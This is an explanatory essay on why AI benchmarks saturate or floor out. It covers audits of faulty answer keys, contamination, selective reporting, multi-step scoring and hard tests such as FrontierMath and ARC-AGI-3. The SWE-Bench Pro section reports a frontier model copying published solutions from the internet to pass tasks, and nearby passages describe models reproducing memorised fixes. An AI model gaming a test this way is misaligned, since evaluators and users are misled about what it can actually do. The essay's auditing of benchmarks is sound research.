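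LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table, but its top score was only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues accept that this suggests stagnation rather than a completed task. The headline count of 29 includes every benchmark with an index of 0.7 or more, so it must mix stagnated benchmarks with saturated ones, and the paper doesn't report how many of each.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reported results. It counted a benchmark as saturated if any model had scored at least 80%, and 27 of the 52 met that definition. Of the other 25, 15 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024.

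Both surveys put the proportion of saturated benchmarks at about half, but this is largely a coincidence because they measured different things. The index would count LiveBench as saturated, but LiveBench would narrowly miss the 80% threshold. A benchmark whose top five models scored 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75% would meet the threshold while still separating the models well. Checking both the gap between scores and how high they are would improve on either method.

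Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks tend to saturate faster, within one to three years. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 45% of benchmarks over five years old had an index below 0.7. The discrepancy may arise because some old leaderboards no longer add the newest models, so their top five scores may come from models of quite different strength.

### Writing benchmarks

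*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) extended the index to seven benchmarks of creative writing and related skills. All but one were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, all had top scores near 100%.

Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks have a limit on reliability that no model can exceed. The limit is defined as

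R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt removes. (This R* has nothing to do with the R in the saturation index.) For an arithmetic problem, the prompt settles the answer and R* is 1. If someone asks for a moving story, the prompt leaves open what would move that particular reader. Some of the missing information could be supplied, such as the reader's favourite authors, but Majumdar argues that some of it has no fixed value and so can never be.

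Writing could plausibly have a limit of this kind, but the seven benchmarks are weak evidence for it. The saturation index treats every item as either right or wrong. Writing benchmarks often use graded marks from a judge, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that judge-based scores need their own estimates of noise. For marks between 0 and 1 with an average of s, the variance can't exceed s(1 − s), and it reaches that value only if every mark is 0 or 1. Graded marks usually vary less, so the index overstates their noise and therefore the saturation. For example, if the marks have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula uses a standard deviation of 0.4. Correcting this would reduce an index of 0.95 to 0.44.

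The top scores may also be low because a judge is reluctant to give full marks, or because today's models don't write very well yet. In the second case, these benchmarks would be stagnated. The theory concerns how closely an output can match one desired text, whereas a judge can give high marks to many different stories. Having the same judge mark work by excellent human writers would help test these explanations. If the writers scored far above the models, the models would not be at the limit of the task.

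### Mastery or lost resolution

When the top models really are close to a benchmark's ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues see two possible interpretations. The models may have mastered the task, in which case saturation is good news, or the benchmark may no longer distinguish between models with important differences, giving them nearly the same score.

The same benchmark result can satisfy someone who only needs a model to do the task, but someone who wants to know whether the models are still improving needs another test.

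On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the best made four errors and the fifth made nine. A difference of five problems out of 500 is too small to show much about the models' relative ability. The scores are good evidence that all five can solve most problems of this type, unless they memorised the answers, which is a concern because Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known issue for MATH-500.

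Deveci and Ataman note that scores often drop when a new benchmark replaces an old one, and they suggest contamination as a possible cause. But the new benchmarks are usually harder as well, so a drop alone doesn't show that models had memorised the old problems. Testing them on new problems of the same difficulty would show whether they had. Researchers can check that the two sets match in difficulty by giving both to people or to models that predate the old benchmark.

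If scores hold up on fresh items, the next step is to examine the remaining errors. If most of them are due to faults in the answer key or the scoring, as auditors have found with many failed tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the models may be at the effective ceiling. If the remaining failures are on valid items, the models haven't fully mastered the task. Breaking results down by skill also helps, because two models with the same total may be weak in different areas.

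Another possible sign of mastery is that scores stop changing when someone rewords the questions or makes other small changes to the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite work by Ashury-Tahan and others, who found that this brittleness declines sharply as benchmarks saturate. Part of the decline may be a ceiling effect, however, because a model that gets 99% right can gain at most one point from rewording, while a model at 60% can rise or fall much further.

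The most direct way to test for lost resolution is to use harder items in the same subject. Agarwal and Jain compared Indian models, including Sarvam-105B, with four frontier models. Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, high enough for third place among the top five in Akhtar and colleagues' data, and no model could beat that score by more than 1.4 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools such as web search allowed, it scored 11.2%, against 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, so this comparison doesn't test mathematics alone, but it shows that a near-tie on an easy benchmark can be a poor guide to how far apart two models are.

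*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in the evaluation of language models, notes that a saturated benchmark may still serve as a coarse filter. A score of 60% on MATH-500 would now be a clear sign that a model was well behind.

### When developers stop reporting a test

Leaderboards also depend on which results developers choose to publish. Deveci and Ataman studied three companies and found that after a company's models did very well on a benchmark, the company tended to report results on that benchmark less often or not at all for its later models.

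By August 2026, none of the four frontier models in Agarwal and Jain's comparison (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) had a published score on MMLU or MATH-500, two of the best-known tests, though Sarvam-105B did. Agarwal and Jain rightly point out that a missing score has several possible explanations, including that the developer didn't run the test or kept the result private. A missing score therefore doesn't prove saturation, and a developer could drop a benchmark because its model did badly.

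*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

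The popularity rankings of MMLU and MATH fit the idea that leading developers move on from easy tests. MMLU ranked first among fully open-source models, sixth among models with downloadable weights and 35th among closed models, which included many of the strongest at the time. MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, ranked second, 11th and 24th in the same three groups. Baack and colleagues did not test whether saturation caused this pattern, and they interpret developers' choices largely as marketing. Both explanations could be true, because a benchmark on which every rival scores 98% does little to help a developer market its model.

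Independent evaluators also drop saturated tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced several components of its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, when it moved from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks. Evaluators have less reason than developers to hide a bad result, so their decision to drop the old tests is better evidence than a developer's that those tests were no longer informative.

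Selective reporting can make a leaderboard resemble the Flynn-effect pattern of gains at the low end. Suppose the best models reach 98% on a benchmark and their developers stop reporting results on it. Smaller developers keep reporting, and their scores rise from 80% to 97% over the next two years. The leaderboard would then show weaker models catching up with a fixed top score, but the strongest new models would be missing from it.

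## Audits of individual AI benchmarks

When the best models on a benchmark all score around 93%, the leaderboard can't show whether the remaining 7% of items are too hard for them or faulty. To find out, someone has to check each failure, and auditors have now done this for several of the best-known benchmarks.

In a typical audit, experts re-solve the items and mark those where the answer key is wrong or more than one answer is defensible. They repair or delete the faulty items, then rescore the models on the cleaned set. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes another kind of fault, in which the grading software rejects a correct answer because of its format, such as "4.00" when the key has "4".

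Many benchmark errors are mundane. In one item from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The item asks how many he brought, but the answer key gives 9 instead of 6. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which produced cleaned "platinum" test sets, found errors in fifteen benchmarks.

Wrong answer keys hardly matter while models are weak. The next table assumes that 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that the model's answer never matches a wrong key.

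| Correct on sound items | Score | Share of errors due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% on sound items has eliminated four-fifths of its real errors, but its overall score rises by less than four points.

### Finding the faulty items

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) reports that MMLU-Redux, an early audit published in 2024, put MMLU's error rate at 6.49%. If a faultless test-taker would miss every faulty item, the effective ceiling is about 93.5%. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives a slightly higher rate, 6.7%, and reports that the errors cluster in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The ceiling is therefore lower in those subjects, which can affect rankings as well as scores.

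Experts' time is expensive, so auditors often start with the questions that models get wrong. This also works for exams written for humans. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam.

This approach overlooks faulty items that models pass. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items in 15 benchmark sets, ranging from 0.6% of one set to 18.2% of another. The report acknowledges that the audit couldn't detect defects in items that all the selected models had answered correctly. Correcting only the items that models fail can raise their scores but rarely lowers them, so a fair estimate of the error rate also needs a sample of the items they pass.

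An answer key can be correct even when many models agree on a different answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions where at least half the models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. A language model with access to authoritative sources checked about 1,000 of these questions and found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and correct in 65.4%.

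Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by checking which models disagreed with the key. On a hard item, stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker models do, but match a wrong key less often. For each item, they fitted a four-parameter item response curve twice, first with its upper limit (the probability that a very strong model matches the key) fixed at 1 and then with it fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. The data were the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys.

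That figure probably makes the screening look slightly more accurate than it is. GPT-5.4 classified keys as wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so disagreement between strong models and the key was used both to flag an item and as evidence that its key was wrong.

### The ceiling of GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. The testing firm Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores on the page were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of about one and a half questions.

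Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, or about 16, may be invalid, according to the benchmark directory LabIndex. If all 16 had wrong answer keys, a faultless test-taker would score about 92%, but several models have scored higher. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page lists a score of 96.4%, or 191 questions correct, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in an Epoch AI run of October 2026.

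The estimate may be too high, the model may have learned some of the wrong keys in training, or the invalid questions may be ambiguous. If each of the 16 had two defensible options, a faultless test-taker would match the key on about half of them and score 96%. The effective ceiling therefore depends on what is wrong with the items, and subtracting the error rate from 100% gives only its minimum.

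An earlier analysis, *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou et al., 2025), found more headroom on GPQA Diamond than on any of the ten other benchmarks it covered. It measured an item's headroom as the slope of the item's curve at the ability of the best model tested. A steep slope means that a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to get the item right. On the simple item curve, this slope equals the item's information, so it shrinks as models' ability rises past the item's difficulty. Headroom measured with one year's best model can therefore be gone by the next year. GPQA Diamond also ranked tenth of the 11 benchmarks for the upper limits of its items' curves, so some of the missing points were probably out of reach even in that study.

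### Humanity's Last Exam after repairs

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that the leading models of the time had failed. Selecting questions this way collects faulty ones along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) showed this effect in image recognition. On images chosen because earlier models had failed them, 36 other models were right only 22% of the time, and 48% of their errors were on mislabeled images.

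In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 items unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections for the faulty items that seemed repairable, and the reviewers approved 1,143 of these after revision. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, because settling them would take rarer expertise or assumptions that the questions don't state.

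One repaired item is about what share of a language model's draft an identical model should accept when checking it. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in drafting and checking. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware.

The next table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer changed.

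| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

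Scores on the full set rose by 8 to 12 points without changing the order of the models. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

All seven models scored higher on the repaired items than on the whole exam, Grok 4.1 by 14 points. One likely reason is that some of these questions were never very hard, and got into the exam only because the answer key was wrong and models' correct answers were counted as errors. The models' own attempts may also have influenced the corrections, which would inflate the later scores, although experts made the final decisions. More than a quarter of the items are still uncertain, so the score a faultless test-taker would get is unknown.

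### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

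Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the problems so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

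Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one problem came from a code change that had fixed three issues, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

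The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the effective ceiling was about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. In that case, most of the 19 points between the best score and 100% were due to the benchmark.

Some models used information that was missing from the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The tests for one of these problems required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software project Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

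OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this had added to any model's score. Its conclusion that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real-world ability therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

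OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. A forum post the next day was titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Agents supervised by researchers had found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, while human engineers had put the figure at 34.1%. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

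If about 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Many of the broken tasks must therefore have been passable. Some were too easy, and the engineers found that tests accepted incomplete solutions in 9.4% of the benchmark. Internet access also inflated scores. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up after they blocked access to the site, a difference of nearly 16 points on the full benchmark.

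Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When one engineer rewrote an instruction, a second who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 11 systems, failed four of the 642 tasks in the new version, for a score of 99.4%. The weakest system scored 87.2%.

Faults in this test did cause most of the missing points. Dan and colleagues looked at 18 tasks that every system had failed before they repaired the instructions, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. But the repaired benchmark has almost no room to measure differences among the best systems. Even the 51 hardest tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, can't reliably separate the top four. Removing faults raises the effective ceiling without adding harder tasks. The models may also have memorized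 some of the fixes, which were public before developers trained the models, so the 99.4% score could overstate how well they would do on new tasks of the same difficulty.

### How leaked questions change the pattern of gains

A model that has memorised an item can answer it correctly without being able to solve it. If a model could solve a share a of the items unaided, and has memorised a random share m of all the items, its expected score is

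score = a + m(1 − a).

Suppose two models have each memorised a quarter of a benchmark. Without memorisation, one would score 50% and the other 90%. With it, they score 62.5% and 92.5%. The weaker model gains 12.5 points and the stronger one 2.5, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. Equal memorisation raises the weaker model's score more, even when neither model's ability has changed and the benchmark has plenty of hard items.

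Developers can also train towards a test without using its items, for example by practising on similar problems or releasing whichever version of a model scores best. The model may learn a real skill, but a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests.

Wrong keys help detect both practices, because a model with no exposure has little reason to match them. Land and Bikel examined reward models, which score other models' answers by how much people would like them. On items with wrong keys, most reward models matched the key 38% of the time, but one, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched it 78% of the time. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public sources that overlap with those behind the benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell whether test items got into the training data by accident or the developers tuned the model too closely to the benchmarks.

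Zhou and colleagues instead looked for items that even weak models answered correctly far more often than they would by guessing. They found many and suggest that the answers had leaked. With only 12 models, however, a leaked item is hard to distinguish from a very easy one.

Rewriting the questions is a more direct check, since a memorised answer should be less useful when the details change. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. But *VeRA* (2026) found no overall drop on GPQA Diamond, where sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the 198 original questions and 79.42% on 871 variants of them.

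This makes memorised wording a less likely explanation for the high scores on GPQA Diamond, but doesn't rule it out. Language models checked the answers to the variants, which may have favoured questions on which models tend to agree. Partly for this reason, *VeRA* doesn't treat the comparison as a test of familiarity. The variants are also similar enough to the originals that training on the originals could raise scores on both.

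Leaked items violate measurement invariance, because two equally able models no longer have the same expected score if only one has seen the answers. The closest human parallel is Fox and Mitchum's letter series, where later generations may have found the hidden groupings easier because they had met similar puzzles before. But familiarity with a type of puzzle helps a person solve new examples of it, whereas a memorised answer helps with only one item. People of one generation also share much of their schooling and culture, while two models released in the same week may have had very different training data. An invariance check that compares 2025 models with 2026 models could therefore miss large differences within each year.

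A wrong key alone doesn't violate invariance, because it costs equally able models the same mark.

### The two halves of MMLU

A benchmark with correct answer keys and no leaks can still give a misleading total score if it combines several abilities. Paquin and Jain examined this using 1,000 open models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU items. They compared the items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which make up 22% of the test, with the rest. Because they compared groups of items rather than groups of test-takers, this isn't strictly a test of measurement invariance.

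The models' abilities in the two halves correlated at 0.965. Paquin and Jain emphasise that this is reliably below 1, and conclude that MMLU mostly measures recall of facts instead of reasoning. But a correlation that high means the two abilities share about 93% of their variance. The text features Paquin and Jain used to measure an item's complexity also explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty, which is weak evidence for a claim about what kind of thinking the items require.

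The practical effect is modest too. Of the top 50 models by total score, 11 were outside the top 50 on the STEM items. But the STEM section is short, and random sets with the same number of items displaced about seven models on average.

One check by Paquin and Jain shows how a floor effect can create a false finding. Stronger models seemed to lose more accuracy than weaker ones as questions required more reasoning steps, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the effect of extra steps. Paquin and Jain simulated answers with no such relationship and still got a correlation of −0.90. Weak models already score close to the 25% they would get by guessing, so harder questions can't lower their scores much. Once the analysis allowed for guessing, the relationship remained but was small.

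The high correlation between the two halves may depend on which models Paquin and Jain included. In a thesis on construct validity, or whether a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, Kearns argues that the general ability researchers extract from benchmark scores is often little more than a proxy for model size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age.

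Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects several distinct abilities, and benchmark scores measure those abilities with some error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the usual psychological model, after accounting for complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. Paquin and Jain's models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A correlation across that range is poor evidence about whether two frontier models with the same MMLU total are equally good at physics.

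## Very hard AI tests and the floor problem

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually write a harder one from items that the best models fail. This leaves room for higher scores but often creates a floor effect, where most and sometimes all models score close to zero.

### Ten correct steps in a row

Floor effects are especially strong on tasks with many steps, where one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and it never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is then its chance of getting a single step right, raised to the tenth power.

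| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | almost none |
| 90% | 35% | almost none |
| 99% | 90% | almost none |

A developer whose models improved from 50% to 60% to 70% reliability per step would probably see scores of about 0, 0 and 3 out of 100. Two more improvements of the same size would raise the score to 11 and then 35. The graph would look flat and then turn sharply upward, although reliability per step had risen by ten points each time.

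The gains also seem to go mostly to the strongest, as they did on the ten hardest arithmetic items. If a weak model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 60% and a strong model's rises from 80% to 90%, the weak model gains half a point on this test and the strong one gains 24 points.

Adding more tasks of the same kind is an inefficient remedy, since the model with 50% reliability per step would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding even once. Giving credit for each step is much more efficient. On 100 tasks with ten separately marked steps, the models at 50% and 60% would differ by ten points, with a standard error of about two. However, this only works if someone can mark the later steps after an early mistake, and many hard problems have no single agreed list of steps.

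### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps like this in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic and various other tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply. The paper acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring might be hiding gradual improvement.

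Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, performance rose smoothly with size. Testing on more problems showed that the small models did better than chance. They also created artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by switching to all-or-nothing scores.

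Later work settled part of the dispute. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) sampled answers repeatedly until a model succeeded, which made very low success rates measurable. It found that these rates improved predictably with scale. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. A coarse metric can therefore create a jump, and probably created many of those reported in 2022, but some abilities seem to have thresholds.

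A jump in the score can also matter in practice even when ability has improved smoothly. Software that is useless when it completes a ten-step task 0.1% of the time may be very useful when it completes the task 90% of the time.

### Two hard exams since their launch

Phan, Gatti and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. They kept only questions that leading models had failed, so those models were bound to score badly at first. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering each question correctly, it will usually fail during screening and later get about 10% of the surviving questions right. The first record score on Codesota's tracker for the exam is 9.1%. Differences between models near that level were hard to interpret because models not used in the screening had an advantage.

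The exam became more informative as scores rose. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a year. Codesota lists a record score of 54.0% for April 2026, but the same page lists the best score as 34.6%, so it may be mixing results from different conditions. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, the models' scores were already spread widely enough for 2,500 questions to measure the models well.

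The exam still separates strong models. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* gives 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because both models answered the same questions, the gap is roughly 2.3 standard errors, just enough to tell them apart. It is unclear how much higher scores can go, because some answer keys are still in doubt.

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was useful for a shorter time. When it came out in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI later added a small number of exceptionally hard problems, called Tier 4, to the base set of Tiers 1–3.

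In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. When the best single score was still 50%, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that Epoch AI expected saturation within a year or two. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, and scores on Tier 4 had risen even faster.

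| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original, 48 private problems |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Repaired, 41 private problems |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Repaired |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Repaired |

The results on the original test come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the scores of those two models, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the last score from OpenAI's launch announcement.

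The rise from 38% to 75% is partly due to repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (two of them public) and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, the original ceiling was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 60% of the sound problems. This assumption is extreme, since models may have passed some of the faulty problems, but it shows how much the change of version could matter.

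Even so, the models improved a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later. If every problem took ten steps, reliability per step would have had to rise from about 79% to nearly 99%.

Tier 4 has too few problems to separate models of similar ability well. GPT-5.2 Pro set its record by solving 15 problems, up from the previous record of nine, but chance could explain the difference. The test is now also saturated. GPT-6 Astra's score works out to 40 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could solve only one more.

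OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. The earlier results don't suggest this, because the models scored higher on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the withheld problems and 18% of those OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% and 25%.

### From floor to ceiling in six months

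ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but every frontier model scored below 1% at launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, ARC Prize had reported a score of 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

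That score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by the model's provider, so the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
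|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra effort makes a large difference in the standard harness, but its effect barely shows in the provider's harness, where scores are near the ceiling at every setting. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore still separate models in the standard harness, but it has almost no room left to separate strong models in the provider's harness.

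The comparison also shows that a score near zero gives little information about what a model lacks. The games require a model to explore, work out the rules, identify a goal and plan, and a serious weakness in any of these can ruin its score. Astra could do all four, but it scored much lower when it had to manage its own memory. Some of the models that scored below 1% at launch may also have had most of the necessary abilities.

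### Problems nobody has solved

Open research problems leave much more room for scores to rise. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

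A score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's 3%, so on the scores alone, Astra's lead over any one of the other models could be luck. Repeated attempts provide better evidence, and they suggest that Astra is better, at least on the two conjectures it resolved. It resolved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other models each tried both conjectures once, and all eight attempts failed.

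With larger budgets, Astra resolved three more conjectures in some of its attempts. Its 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. Some of those 56 may be just out of reach and others may stay open for decades, but a score of zero doesn't distinguish between them. The zeros may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to translate it into Lean.

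Low scores on open problems can go out of date quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved in the months before December 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. But we can't convert these successes into a benchmark score, because the number of failed attempts is mostly unknown and people guided some of the work. The Erdős benchmark, by contrast, has a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget.

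One test can have a floor for some systems and a ceiling for others. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known but unpublished solutions. The best system answered nine correctly, GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven, and a system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, answered none. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Thirty experts also read the solutions for the project and judged the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Their comparison gave a rough indication of the system's ability despite its score of zero.

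### Who writes the hard items

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, the useful signal in a benchmark shrinks to its hardest items, and that very few experts can write more of them. In their model, an item's power to separate frontier models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of frontier models, and z is how far leaks or targeted training have exposed the item. Like an item's information in the Rasch model, φ is largest when difficulty equals capability, so new items have to be harder as models improve.

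The formula supports a slightly different conclusion from the paper's abstract. The most useful items are close to the models' current ability, and not necessarily the hardest. The Erdős conjectures that no model has resolved are extremely hard, but they don't distinguish between the models.

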